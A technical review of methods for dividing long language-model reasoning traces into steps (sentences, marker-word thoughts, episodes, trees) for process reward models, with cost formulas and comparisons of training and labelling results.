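Reasoning models write long traces before they answer, including guesses, checks and abandoned attempts. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, gave 15 models 100 problems from Omni-MATH. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an average of 9,250 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, wrote 690.

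Splitting a trace of this length at blank lines produces very many steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an average of 111.7 paragraphs per trace in a sample of 100. At eight rollouts per step, labelling one such trace would take almost 900 rollouts, compared with 32 for the four-line pens solution. Even Gwak and colleagues, who defend splitting at blank lines, concede that there has been little direct testing of any way to divide reasoning into steps.

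Cost is only part of the problem. A line of a long trace can also contain both a mistake and its correction.

### One label for a mistake and its retraction

Suppose a reasoning model works on the pens problem (twelve pens at £3 each, 25% off, change from £50) and writes:

1. Twelve pens at £3 come to £36.
2. Maybe 25% off means £25 off, so the price is £11. Wait, that's not right.
3. 25% of 36 is 9.
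4. So the price is 36 − 9 = 27.
5. Let me verify: 25% of 36 is 9, and 36 − 9 = 27.
6. The change is 50 − 27 = 23.

The answer is right, but line 2 is hard to label. An annotator who marks the first error, as in ProcessBench, could choose line 2 and leave the next four lines unlabelled, although they contain most of the work that leads to the answer. Rollouts would probably label line 2 correct. If the model's chance of success is 95% after line 1, 60% after the false price and 95% again after "Wait, that's not right," rollouts from the end of line 2 would show no drop.

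Under the rule in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the false guess is an error. The rule makes annotators more consistent, but a PRM trained on the labels would learn to penalise line 2 even though nothing later uses the £11 price. If annotators excused retracted errors instead, and a step ended at the false price, a PRM that reads from left to right would have to score that step without access to any later retraction.

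Line 5 is true but repeats lines 3 and 4. A labeller following PRM800K's instructions might mark it neutral, while PRMBench counts redundant steps as errors. Neither label records that the model was checking its work.

The table shows what happens to the mistake under five ways of dividing the trace. A "thought" here starts at "Wait" or "Let me verify", and an episode is a run of sentences with the same purpose.

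| Unit | Pieces | Where the false price is | Where the retraction is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 6 | Line 2 | Line 2 |
| Sentence | 7 | In its own sentence | In the next sentence |
| Thought | 3 | With the correct total | With the correct price |
| Episode | 6 | In its own episode | In the next episode |
| Tree of thoughts | 5 | On its own branch | On the next branch |

### Sentences

Dividing by sentence separates the false price from its retraction. It also makes each step more likely to serve a single purpose. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* sorts the pieces of a trace by the mental process they show, such as deriving a result or organising information. In its sample of 100 traces, 89.0% of sentences showed only one process, compared with 73.2% of paragraphs. But dividing by sentence also raised the number of pieces per trace from 111.7 to 182.3, so annotators would have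 63% more pieces to label.

About one sentence in nine still contained more than one process. For example, the first sentence of line 2 contains a guess about what the discount means, followed by a price calculation.

The paper keeps paragraphs as its default unit. Across its corpus, 82.2% of paragraphs show a single process, and switching to sentences changed the overall mix of labels only slightly. Paragraphs are a reasonable unit for describing how models reason, since the mixed ones have little effect on the totals. Mixed steps matter more for a PRM because it learns from the individual labels.

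A sentence can also be too small to serve as a step. Belkhiter and colleagues point out that one step of mathematical reasoning often takes several sentences. A sentence like "Wait, that's not right" can't be judged without the one before it.

A label sometimes depends on much earlier text. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) divides traces into sentences or clauses with a median length of 16 tokens, and GPT-5.5 labels each with one of six behaviours, such as reflection or restatement. It reads the full trace for each label because the same equation could be a new result, a remembered fact or a repetition. In the pens trace, "36 − 9 = 27" is a new result in line 4 and a check in line 5.

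*MEMENTO* (2026) groups sentences into larger blocks and trains models to summarise such blocks of their own reasoning, using 228,000 traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The researchers first asked a strong model to divide a whole trace into blocks, then switched to a simpler task in which a GPT-5 model scores each gap between sentences from 0 (the middle of a thought) to 3 (a major transition). A program chooses the block boundaries from those scores.

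A block that suits a summary may not suit a PRM as a step. If a block ended at the £11 price, its summary could preserve the mistake, so the same block should include the retraction. But if a PRM has to locate mistakes, the mistake and its retraction should be in separate steps.

Splitting at sentence boundaries has also worked well in training. In *Learning to Revise Reasoning with Segment-wise On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model learns from its own segments paired with a teacher's rewrites. The method picks an important position in the student's text and extends the segment in both directions until it reaches a boundary.

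Splitting at full stops worked best overall. Splitting at commas could separate an operation from its justification, and did clearly worse on the coding test HumanEval+. Splitting at newlines came close to full stops on Codeforces, another coding test, but also did worse on HumanEval+. Fixed-length segments nearly matched full stops on one maths test but fell behind on another, the 2026 AIME.

### Thoughts that begin with a marker word

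Reasoning models often signal a change of direction with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Cutting at those words gives fewer, longer pieces than cutting at every sentence. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), which detects false claims in reasoning, cuts at five such words and at paragraph breaks where the reasoning changes. It cut traces from Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME this way and gave each piece one of three labels.

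Three verifiers then checked some of the labels. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several people after discounting chance, was 0.76. They judged traces that had already been cut into pieces, so the figure doesn't measure whether they would have made the cuts in the same places.

The number of thoughts depends on the list of words used to split the trace. In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), a finer list raised the average from 22.5 to 33.5 segments per trace and improved training.

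In the pens trace, cutting at "Wait" and "Let me verify" gives three thoughts. The first contains the correct total and the false price, so labelling it wrong would also penalise a correct multiplication. The second begins with the retraction and is entirely correct. Together, these two labels are more informative than a single label on line 2, but the second still doesn't show that the model has withdrawn its mistake.

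*ReasonOps* (2026) finds its markers automatically, without human labels. It collected 44,662 traces from 12 models and counted sentence openings. It kept openings that occur in at least 100 traces and across a range of subjects, then grouped those with similar meanings. Counting the openings took less than three minutes on one processor core.

The sequence of groups partly predicts whether an answer is right. Given one right and one wrong attempt at the same problem, a classifier that uses only these groups ranks the right one higher about 70% of the time, or 80% on AIME problems, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the first half of the trace, it ranks the right one higher 66% of the time. *ReasonOps* also found that groups expressing reflection are associated with better results on hard problems and worse results on easy ones.

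The groups are much better for identifying which model wrote a trace. A classifier that used only how often each group occurs scored 0.987 on this task, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Marker words therefore partly reflect a model's style, and a list that suits one model may work poorly for another. For this reason, Banfi and colleagues made a separate list for each model.

### Episodes

Li and colleagues label sentences by their role in solving the problem. Their framework, ThinkARM, uses a theory that Alan Schoenfeld developed from hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud while solving maths problems. The final version of his theory has seven kinds of episode, and Li and colleagues added an eighth, "Answer", because models often have to present a final answer in a set format.

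The table lists the episodes and each one's share of tokens for Qwen3-32B, which the researchers tested both as a reasoning model and as a non-reasoning model.

| Episode | What the model is doing | Reasoning | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Taking in the question | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Analyze | Working out the problem's structure | 25.6% | 13.0% |
| Plan | Committing to an approach | 7.8% | 6.8% |
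| Implement | Carrying out the approach | 36.9% | 65.8% |
| Explore | Trying out an uncertain idea | 11.6% | 1.0% |
| Verify | Checking whether something is right | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| Monitor | Commenting on progress or confusion | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Answer | Giving the final answer | 3.0% | 2.8% |

In the pens trace, line 1 would probably count as Implement, the false price as Explore and "Wait, that's not right" as Verify. Lines 3 and 4 are both Implement, so they form one episode.

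The traces contained 410,991 sentences, too many to label by hand. Li and colleagues labelled 7,067 of them themselves, covering every model's work on nine problems, and used these labels to compare four language models as annotators. GPT-5's labels matched the human ones most often, on 86.3% of sentences (Cohen's kappa 0.83). GPT-5 then labelled the full collection, using a written guide and its own labels for earlier sentences, and had to justify each label.

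That is good agreement for eight categories, but errors add up in a long trace. The sentences average about 20 tokens, so a typical DeepSeek-R1 trace has around 450 sentences. If GPT-5's error rate is the same throughout, it would label about 60 of them differently from a person.

In most traces from reasoning models, analysis and planning are most common near the start, Implement peaks in the middle, and Verify becomes more common towards the end. The share of tokens in each episode is similar for DeepSeek-R1 and the small models trained on its output, even the one with only 1.5 billion parameters.

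The finding most relevant to PRMs is that, after an Explore episode, models more often commented on their progress or analysed the problem again in correct solutions, whereas in incorrect ones they more often continued calculating or stopped. This suggests that an uncertain guess is a useful place to check a trace, although the association doesn't show that the lack of reflection caused the wrong answers.

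An episode label doesn't show whether a sentence is correct. "Maybe 25% off means £25 off" and "Maybe 25% off means a quarter off" are both labelled Explore, though only the second is right. The label could still help an annotator or a PRM treat a false guess differently from a false conclusion.

Li and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit because sentences are easy to compare across models, but they don't claim it is the best unit. Earlier work using Schoenfeld's theory labelled both paragraphs and sentences.

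### Trees of thoughts

Unlike a list of steps, a tree can show that line 3 of the pens trace replaces the guess in line 2, by putting the two attempts on separate branches. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) built trees from the written reasoning of four frontier models on 80 competition problems.

Marker words wouldn't have worked for all four models, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rarely writes phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me verify". Luo and colleagues therefore made each tree from episodes:

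1. They labelled each small passage with a ThinkARM episode, leaving out "Answer".
2. They started a new thought at every Explore, Verify or Monitor passage.
3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote an outline of the solution's main stages and matched each thought to the stages it worked on. Merely mentioning an earlier result didn't count as working on it.
4. A program added the thoughts to the tree in order. If a thought returned to an earlier stage, it started a new branch there.

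The pens trace has three stages: the total, the discounted price and the change. Its tree would look like this:

```
Total: £36
├── Price: £11
├── Price: £27
└── Price: £27, checked
    └── Change: £23
```

Luo and colleagues measure a tree's width by the largest number of nodes at one stage, and its depth by the last stage it reaches. This tree has five nodes, a width of 3 and a depth of 3. If the model had gone straight to the answer, the tree would be a chain of three nodes, and its depth would still be 3.

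The false price is now a dead end, which shows that the model didn't use it in any later step. But the first correct price is also a dead end, because the check started a new branch. So a program couldn't find abandoned mistakes just by looking for dead ends.

The models' trees differed mostly in width. These are the medians:

| Model | Width | Depth | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 11 | 27 |
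| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 12 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 |

Astra reached about the same depth as the others with far fewer branches. It also covered more of the calculation in each written step. To check that 420,261 divided by 101 is 4,161, Astra wrote one short phrase, while Opus 4.8 wrote out two partial products and added them. A PRM would have fewer places to check in Astra's version, no matter how the text was split.

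One limitation of the trees is that their shape depends on how a language model divides the trace and matches thoughts to stages. Luo and colleagues also caution that the text may not reflect the models' internal reasoning.

Banfi and colleagues instead use a graph in which a step can depend on several earlier ones. Llama-3.1-8B labels how each pair of steps is related, for instance by inference or repetition. A program then merges steps that repeat each other. In the pens trace, the calculation and its check could become one node, which would remove the misleading dead end.

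Labelling pairs takes a lot of work, since a trace with 62 steps has 1,891 of them. On 95 pairs, Llama agreed with the majority of three annotators (an author, an outside reader and Claude Fable) 85.3% of the time. But the majority found only two repetitions among them, so the test gives little evidence of how well Llama identifies repetition, the relation that decides which steps to merge. Across all the traces, 10.8% of steps were part of a repetition.

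### Tests of the segmenters

Most of these figures measure agreement on how to label pieces of text, and few measure agreement on where the pieces begin and end. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which sorts pieces into types such as planning, assumption and conclusion, also gave models the correct boundaries before comparing the models with human annotators.

*ReasoningFlow* tried having a language model find the boundaries, but the pieces didn't always match the original text, and some were over 10,000 characters long. It now starts with a rule that splits at a blank line only if the text before it ends with a full stop and the text after it begins with a capital letter. A language model then divides these pieces further. If blank lines separated the six lines of the pens trace, the blank-line rule would join line 3 to line 2, because line 3 begins with a number.

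The segmenting model might also stop too early, because traces often state an answer and then go on checking it. *Apriel-Reasoner* therefore prompts the model to continue to the last character. Aichberger and colleagues avoid much of the work by dividing a failed trace only until they have ten complete steps, since they only need to find an early step to replace.

*SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning, tested segmenters against boundaries that people had marked in 200 traces. Two methods based on BERT, a small language model, scored 0.41 and 0.46, where 1 means a perfect match. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored above 0.8, and GPT-4o's boundaries matched the human ones most closely. Small models can do better when the task is easier, as Tam and colleagues' classifier did when it only had to decide whether to split at each newline.

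Banfi and colleagues' marker-word parser divided 545 traces into an average of 62.1 steps each and agreed with GPT-5 Mini on 91.5% of those steps. Of the parser's steps, 8.4% were too long and fewer than 0.1% were too short.

Nearly all the mistakes are steps that combine text GPT-5 Mini would have divided, with about five such steps per trace. For a PRM, these combined steps can hide an error among sound reasoning. The mistakes also seem concentrated in certain traces. In 79.3% of traces, at most 5% of steps were wrong. If the traces were about equally long, the remaining fifth must have had more than 20% of their steps wrong on average to produce the overall figure.

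The comparison may also make the parser look better than it is, because GPT-5 Mini helped choose the marker words from a subset of the traces and then produced the reference division. Banfi and colleagues didn't compare the parser's divisions with human ones or test coding traces.

They had first tried to place boundaries where the meaning of the text changed, using numerical representations of each sentence. They clustered the sentences and tested several ways of finding the best set of cuts, but none gave stable boundaries. The boundaries often followed sentence length and common marker words more closely than the reasoning.

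The widest collection of segmenters is *RT-SEG*, a software package with 20 methods and five ways of combining them. The methods include splitting at newlines or marker words, measuring entropy, detecting changes of topic and asking a language model directly. One of them, described in Text Technology Lab's *RTZeroShotSeqClassification*, labels each sentence separately and merges neighbours with the same label. One of its label sets, Thought Anchor, separates "active computation" from "self checking". Telling these apart often requires earlier text, which this method doesn't use.

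Text Technology Lab's *Evaluation & Metrics* explains how to compare two segmentations in *RT-SEG*, but gives no results for the 20 methods. The main score counts two boundaries as a match if they are within a chosen number of characters of each other. If $p$ is the share of boundaries in the first segmentation that have a match in the second, and $r$ is the share in the second that have a match in the first, then

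$$B = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

The score depends heavily on the permitted distance. The pens trace has five boundaries between lines and two between thoughts. With a distance of 10 characters, only the boundary before "Let me verify" matches, so $p$ is 1/5, $r$ is 1/2 and the score is 0.29. With a distance of 30, $p$ rises to 3/5 and $r$ to 1, which gives 0.75. The two segmentations still disagree about whether the retraction, "Wait, that's not right", belongs with the mistake, but the retraction is only 23 characters long, so a distance of 30 allows the boundaries to match anyway.

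A fair test would also need more than one person's division of the same text. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) warned against treating any one person's division as the true one. It proposed judging automatic methods by comparing how well they agree with people to how well people agree with each other.

### Which units PRMs have used

Researchers have mostly given PRMs long traces in larger units, such as DeltaBench's sections and the regrouped text in *Beyond the First Error*. Li and colleagues use episodes only to describe traces, and Luo and colleagues use trees the same way. *MEMENTO* and the segment-wise distillation method use their units to train the model that writes the reasoning.

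*RT-SEG* includes a method that uses a PRM to find the steps. According to Text Technology Lab's *RTPRMBase*, Qwen's PRM scores every sentence or clause, and the program cuts wherever the average of the four scores before a possible boundary differs greatly from the average of the four after it.

By default, "large" means above the 60th percentile for that trace. About 40% of the possible boundaries will exceed this threshold even if the scores hardly change, so the number of steps depends more on the threshold than on the reasoning. The PRM also has to score single sentences and clauses before anyone knows whether they are sensible steps.

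Banfi and colleagues came closest to testing marker-word steps for process supervision. They trained one model to predict from a trace's graph whether its final answer was right, then used it to choose among five answers to each question from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test.

| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the five answers | 43.2% |
| PRM | 47.1% |
| Outcome reward model | 50.8% |
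| Graph | 54.5% |
| Graph and entropy | 56.1% |
| Perfect choice | 68.3% |

The graph model beat the PRM without reading any of the text. This is striking, even though the graph model had the advantage of training on other questions from the same test.

A second model used the graph to judge individual steps, with GPT-5 Mini's judgments as labels. It recognised 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of steps with a clear error, such as a wrong calculation. The connections between steps can show that line 5 of the pens trace repeats earlier work, but finding the mistake in line 2 requires reading the line itself.

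## Experiments that vary step size: labelling cost, credit and accuracy

Shorter steps can locate a mistake more precisely, but labelling them takes more work. With Monte Carlo labels, the compute required depends on the length of the solution and the number of steps.

### What the rollouts cost

Suppose a solution has $T$ tokens in $K$ equal steps, and a model runs $M$ rollouts from each boundary between steps. The end of the solution needs no rollouts because its answer is already there to check. A rollout from the end of step $k$ has to write the rest of the solution, which is about $T(1 - k/K)$ tokens if rollouts are as long as the original. Adding up the boundaries gives

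$$C = M \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} T\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right) = \frac{M\,T\,(K-1)}{2}$$

For a 700-token solution with 16 rollouts per boundary, that comes to:

| Steps | Tokens per step | Tokens to generate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 117 | 28,000 |
| 10 | 70 | 50,400 |
| 700 | 1 | 3.9 million |

The first two rows are close to the figures for StepWiser's small policy, which wrote about six chunks, compared with nearly ten steps when splitting at double newlines. The saving comes from fewer steps, as with *AdaptiveStep* on code, and the formula does not depend on where the boundaries fall.

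Long traces take many more tokens to label because they are longer and usually have more steps. If steps stay the same length, doubling the length of a trace roughly quadruples the number of tokens needed to label it. A trace of 9,250 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's average on the Omni-MATH problems, would take about 8.2 million tokens to label if it had 112 paragraphs.

### OmegaPRM's search for the first error

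A PRM that learns only from the steps up to the first error doesn't need rollouts at every boundary. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used this to cut the cost. Their method, OmegaPRM, finds the first error by binary search:

1. Take a solution with a wrong answer and run eight rollouts from its midpoint.
2. If any rollout reaches the right answer, keep the second half. If none does, keep the first half.
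3. Repeat on the half that remains, until it is short enough to count as one step.

The search takes about $\log_2 K$ rounds. With 16 steps, it needs four rounds, while labelling every boundary would need 15 sets of rollouts. On average, each round starts halfway through the solution, so the search generates about $M\,T \log_2 K / 2$ tokens. For a 700-token solution and eight rollouts per round, that is 11,200 tokens, compared with 42,000 for labelling every boundary.

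The search saves more tokens as steps get shorter, because halving their length adds only one round. Searching down to a single token would take ten rounds and about 28,000 tokens, while running rollouts after every token would take almost 2 million.

The search works only if some rollouts started before the mistake succeed and none started after it do. The pens solution does not meet this condition if the policy has a 25% chance of correcting itself after the false line "36 − 9 = 25". The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is then $1 - 0.75^8$, or 90%, so the search would usually pass over line 3 and identify line 4 as the mistake, although its subtraction is correct. With 16 rollouts it would do so 99% of the time, so extra rollouts make this error more likely.

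On hard problems, the search can make the opposite error and place the mistake too early. If the policy has only a 10% chance of success from a point before the mistake, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the search moves to the wrong half. It never looks at the other half again, so it can't recover. Luo and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by removing problems that were too easy or too hard for the policy.

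They also let a step be any run of tokens, ignoring line breaks. They aimed for about 16 steps per solution because most solutions in PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd* have fewer than 20. Many of *Math-Shepherd*'s steps already seemed incoherent to them, and they suggested that a PRM can learn without meaningful step boundaries.

To test the resulting PRM, Gemini Pro wrote 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and each PRM's scores weighted a vote among them. Accuracy was 69.4% with OmegaPRM's data, 67.6% with PRM800K, and 67.2% with labels made by the *Math-Shepherd* method using the same Gemini model. An unweighted vote also scored 67.2%. So a PRM can be useful even if its step boundaries are arbitrary. These results don't show whether arbitrary boundaries do any harm, because OmegaPRM also chose its solutions differently, and the paper has no version of the search that stops at line breaks.

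With the same amount of computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million data points, 75 times the 200,000 produced by labelling every step. By the formula above, searching 16 pieces should reduce the computation by a factor of just under four. The rest of the difference presumably comes mostly from reusing rollouts. OmegaPRM keeps them in a tree, and a failed rollout becomes the next solution to search.

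### How small an effect rollouts can detect

Binary search reduces the number of rollouts but doesn't make each success rate more precise. A step's measured effect is the difference between two of these rates, so its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{k-1}(1 - V_{k-1}) + V_k(1 - V_k)}{M}}$$

Near a success rate of 0.5, with 16 rollouts at each boundary, this standard error is about 0.18. A step would have to change the success rate by about 0.35 to be detectable at two standard errors. Detecting an effect of 0.032, the average He and Li measured for steps in successful solutions, would take about 2,000 rollouts per boundary.

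Noise of this size can easily produce wrong labels. StepWiser's rule for its small policy rejects a step if the estimated success rate after it is at most 0.8 times the estimate before it. With 16 rollouts at each boundary, the rule would wrongly reject about 28% of steps that leave the true success rate at exactly 50%.

On a fixed budget, shorter steps also leave fewer rollouts for each boundary. These three choices all cost 28,000 tokens for the 700-token solution:

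| Steps | Rollouts per boundary | Standard error near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 4 | 0.35 |

Whether shorter steps are worth the extra rollouts depends on whether the success rate drops suddenly or gradually. If one wrong number lowers the rate by 0.65, the step containing it shows the full drop however short it is, so shorter steps locate the error more precisely. If a poor approach lowers the rate gradually, each shorter step shows a smaller part of the drop. Going from 6 steps to 12 would halve the drop per step, and detecting it as reliably would take four times as many rollouts at each of more than twice as many boundaries, raising the total number of rollouts almost ninefold.

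A long step can contain both a good idea and a mistake. If the idea raises the success rate by 0.3 and the mistake lowers it by 0.3, the step appears to have had no effect, and running more rollouts cannot fix this.

### RECAP: longer steps did better

Few experiments change step size and almost nothing else, and most of those train a policy rather than a PRM. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Giving Credit Where It's Due* while developing RECAP, a method for training models to reason with less redundancy.

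In RECAP, Claude Haiku 4.5 marks which earlier steps each step depends on. Credit starts at the final answer and passes back along these links, so a step that nothing relies on gets none. The method also measures how much each step raises the log-probability of the right answer. Together these give the step a weight $w_k$, which adjusts the credit $A$ that GRPO would give the whole solution:

$$A_k = (0.7 + 0.3\,w_k)\,A$$

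The experiment on step size used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Splitting its traces at blank lines gave a median of 174 pieces per trace, and 65% had 30 tokens or fewer. Haiku needed about 18 tokens to describe each step's links, so it would reach its 4,096-token limit after roughly 225 steps. In a trial on 76 completed traces, about 29% of the annotations failed.

Zhou and colleagues therefore merged short neighbouring pieces until each trace had no more than a set number of steps. They trained the model with three different limits:

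| Maximum steps | Average tokens per step | Successful annotations | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 152 | 99.2–99.4% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 87 | 98.6–99.6% | 59.6% |
| 150 | 73 | 95.3–96.3% | 59.0% |

The longest reasoning steps did best and also made training faster. But each run lasted only four training steps and used one random seed. The best and worst limits on step length differed by 12 of 510 validation problems, or 2.4 points. That gap could easily be chance, since validation accuracy also moved between 64.5% and 68.0%, with no clear trend, as the weight given to steps that provide context but aren't strictly needed changed.

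Part of the gap may also come from the annotator's output limit. With up to 150 steps, about 4% of traces had no usable links, and an annotator with a higher output limit might have handled them. The output limit can't explain the nine-problem difference between step limits of 50 and 100, because annotation was about equally reliable at both.

The credit formula also limits how much moving a step boundary can change the training signal, because a step with a weight of zero still gets 70% of the ordinary credit.

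### Segment-level attribution: more segments, mixed results

*Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* points the other way. It fine-tunes a model on long traces but trains only on the segments that seem to matter. For each token, the method estimates an attribution $g_i$, which is positive if the token made the right answer more likely and negative if it made it less likely. A segment of $N$ tokens then gets two scores:

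$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_i g_i\right|}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

The method picks the strongest segments until they account for 70% of the total strength, then drops any with a consistency above 0.8. The rationale for the second rule is that a mixture of helpful and harmful tokens often reflects real exploration, while a segment whose tokens are all helpful or all harmful may just restate the answer.

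The original segments began at phrases such as "Wait" and "But wait". A broader list, which included "But" and "Hmm", raised the average from 22.5 segments per trace to 33.5. The results below are averages over six tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy, always taking the likeliest token | Accuracy, sampling | Tokens per answer, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole traces | 44.8% | 50.9% | 10,043 |
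| Selected from 22.5 segments | 46.9% | 51.7% | 9,388 |
| Selected from 33.5 segments | 51.5% | 51.5% | 9,167 |

The finer segments raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the model always took the most likely token, but not when it sampled. The sampled figures are probably more reliable because they average at least six answers per problem. With only one answer per problem, a single problem on the 30-question AIME moves the overall average by more than half a point. The evidence that finer segments shorten answers is stronger, because answers got shorter under both methods.

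Cutting a segment in two can also change what the method counts as important. In the long pens trace, the guess that 25% off means £25 off is followed by "Wait, that's not right." Suppose the guess has a total attribution of −3 and the retraction +2, and all the token attributions within each part have the same sign. As one segment, they have a consistency of 1/5, so the model can learn from them. As two segments, each has a consistency of 1, and the method drops both. When a segment is split, the average consistency of its parts, weighted by their total attribution, is never lower than the consistency of the whole. Finer cuts therefore make the same 0.8 limit stricter.

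### Segment Policy Optimization: small gains below a certain size

*Segment Policy Optimization* tested a much wider range of sizes, using rollouts to assign credit. Its method ends a segment once it contains a fixed number of tokens to which the policy gave a low probability. Stretches of high-probability tokens should hardly change the success rate, so boundaries inside them would waste rollouts.

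The method spreads the uncertain tokens evenly across segments by minimising the sum of the squared counts per segment. If a solution has 20 uncertain tokens and four segments, five in each gives a sum of 100, while a split of 2, 3, 5 and 10 gives 138.

In the experiment, a 1.1-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K. Ending a segment after every two uncertain tokens worked slightly better than after every five, and ending one after every 100 worked much worse. GSM8K solutions are short, so an interval of 100 probably puts nearly all of a solution in one segment. The small gain from using an interval of two instead of five required about two and a half times as many boundaries.

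The interval of five also did better than splitting at line breaks or after a fixed number of tokens, and it used the smallest rollout budget of the three. This is reasonable evidence for placing boundaries by uncertainty, though the methods differed in the number of segments they produced as well as in where they placed the boundaries.

Another comparison helps to show how much the segments themselves contributed. Normally every token in a segment gets its credit, but the method can also train on the uncertain tokens alone. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K:

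| Credit | Training on all tokens | Training on uncertain tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| One value per solution (GRPO) | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| One value per segment | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Segments add 9.3 points when training uses all tokens, but only 3.1 when it uses just those the policy is uncertain about. Training on only the uncertain tokens therefore provides much of the benefit of finer credit without segments.

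These runs used nine rollouts per boundary, which gives a standard error of up to 0.24 for a segment's estimated effect. This is far too noisy to judge a single segment. The noise matters less in reinforcement learning, because the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, and training averages over many segments.

For long reasoning, the method reuses rollouts by arranging them in a three-level tree with six branches at each split. The value of a segment is the average result of the branches below it. On 500 MATH problems, GRPO scored 62.0% and this method scored 73.6% when answers had to fit in about 2,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GRPO scored 84.0% and this method scored 84.8%, so the model had mainly learned to reach its answers in fewer tokens.

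### A variance argument for segments

*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces rollouts with a value model, which learns to predict success from the text so far. PPO normally makes this prediction at every token. The paper's method, SAPO, makes it only at segment boundaries and gives all the tokens in a segment the same credit.

They argue that this makes the value model's training targets less noisy. If $R_t$ is the target at one token and $R_m$ is the target for a segment of $n$ tokens, then

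$$\text{Var}(R_m) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(R_t)}{n}$$

This is the usual result for the average of $n$ independent measurements, and the paper says that it holds when the targets depend only weakly on one another. If every pair of targets has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\text{Var}(R_t)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With three tokens and no correlation, the variance falls by two-thirds. With a correlation of 0.99, it falls by less than 1%.

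In SAPO's setting, the correlation should be high. The only reward comes at the end, apart from a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. Leaving out that penalty, the target at each token in PPO is

$$R_t = (1 - \lambda)\,V_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}$$

where $V_{t+1}$ is the value model's prediction after the token, and $\lambda$ controls how much the target relies on later results. At 0.99, the value SAPO uses, each target is 99% the next token's target. SAPO also doesn't average these targets. It calculates a new one at each segment boundary, so the formula describes a different procedure.

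Segments may also help because they reduce the number of decision points, and the direct influence of the final result shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ at each one. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the start of a 300-token answer gets about 40% of that influence if the answer has 90 segments, compared with 5% if every token counts separately. The PPO baseline used a $\lambda$ of 0.95, which leaves almost no influence after 300 tokens, so some of SAPO's advantage over PPO could come from this setting.

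Gao and colleagues put a boundary at the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, so their "reasoning steps" average about three tokens. On Geo3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, accuracy rose as they increased the share of boundary tokens from 10% to 30%, and fell beyond that. This fits a trade-off between sharing credit too widely and having too many decision points.

They also compared ways of placing the boundaries, using a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images:

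| Boundaries | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newlines | 41.6 | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| "Step 1" labels | 41.6 | 48.1 | 42.8 |
| A fixed number of low-probability tokens | 44.4 | 45.0 | 41.6 |
| Highest-entropy 30% of tokens | 52.8 | 47.3 | 45.8 |

The entropy cut scores far higher on Geo3K, whose training set the model learned from. It leads by three points on MathVerse, but the "Step 1" labels did slightly better on LogicVista. The entropy cut probably makes far more segments than newlines do, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of segment size from that of cut position. Assigning credit by segment wasn't enough by itself. SAPO also limits how far each training update can move the policy, and when it applied that limit to tokens instead of segments, its Geo3K score fell to 47.9, below the 48.8 of a version of PPO with better value estimates.

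### Why the best size differs

The best steps in these experiments ranged from about three tokens for SAPO to about 150 for RECAP. One likely reason is the quality of the reasoning. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* originally left out "But" as a boundary because small distilled models often use it as filler. The broader list of boundary words worked on traces from stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, where the paper suggests that such words more often mark a real change of direction. RECAP's traces came from a small distilled model, and cutting them more finely produces more scraps of text. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has applied the same range of step sizes to traces from both small distilled models and stronger ones.

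The source of the labels matters too, and one experiment measures its effect with the steps held fixed. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, labelled 80,000 *Math-Shepherd* solutions twice. One set of labels came from eight rollouts per step. The other came from how much a step raised the model's log-probability of the right answer, compared with several wrong ones:

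$$r_k = \Delta \log p(\text{right answer}) - \text{average } \Delta \log p(\text{wrong answer})$$

where $\Delta$ is the change the step makes. These labels took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens. A PRM trained on them scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, against 27.7 with rollout labels, and 58.8 against 38.8 on PRMBench.

Labels of this kind don't have the sampling noise of rollouts, so their precision should suffer less when steps are shorter. But Lee and colleagues found them unreliable early in a solution, when the model is still far from an answer. Using rollouts for only the first step raised the ProcessBench score to 36.8.

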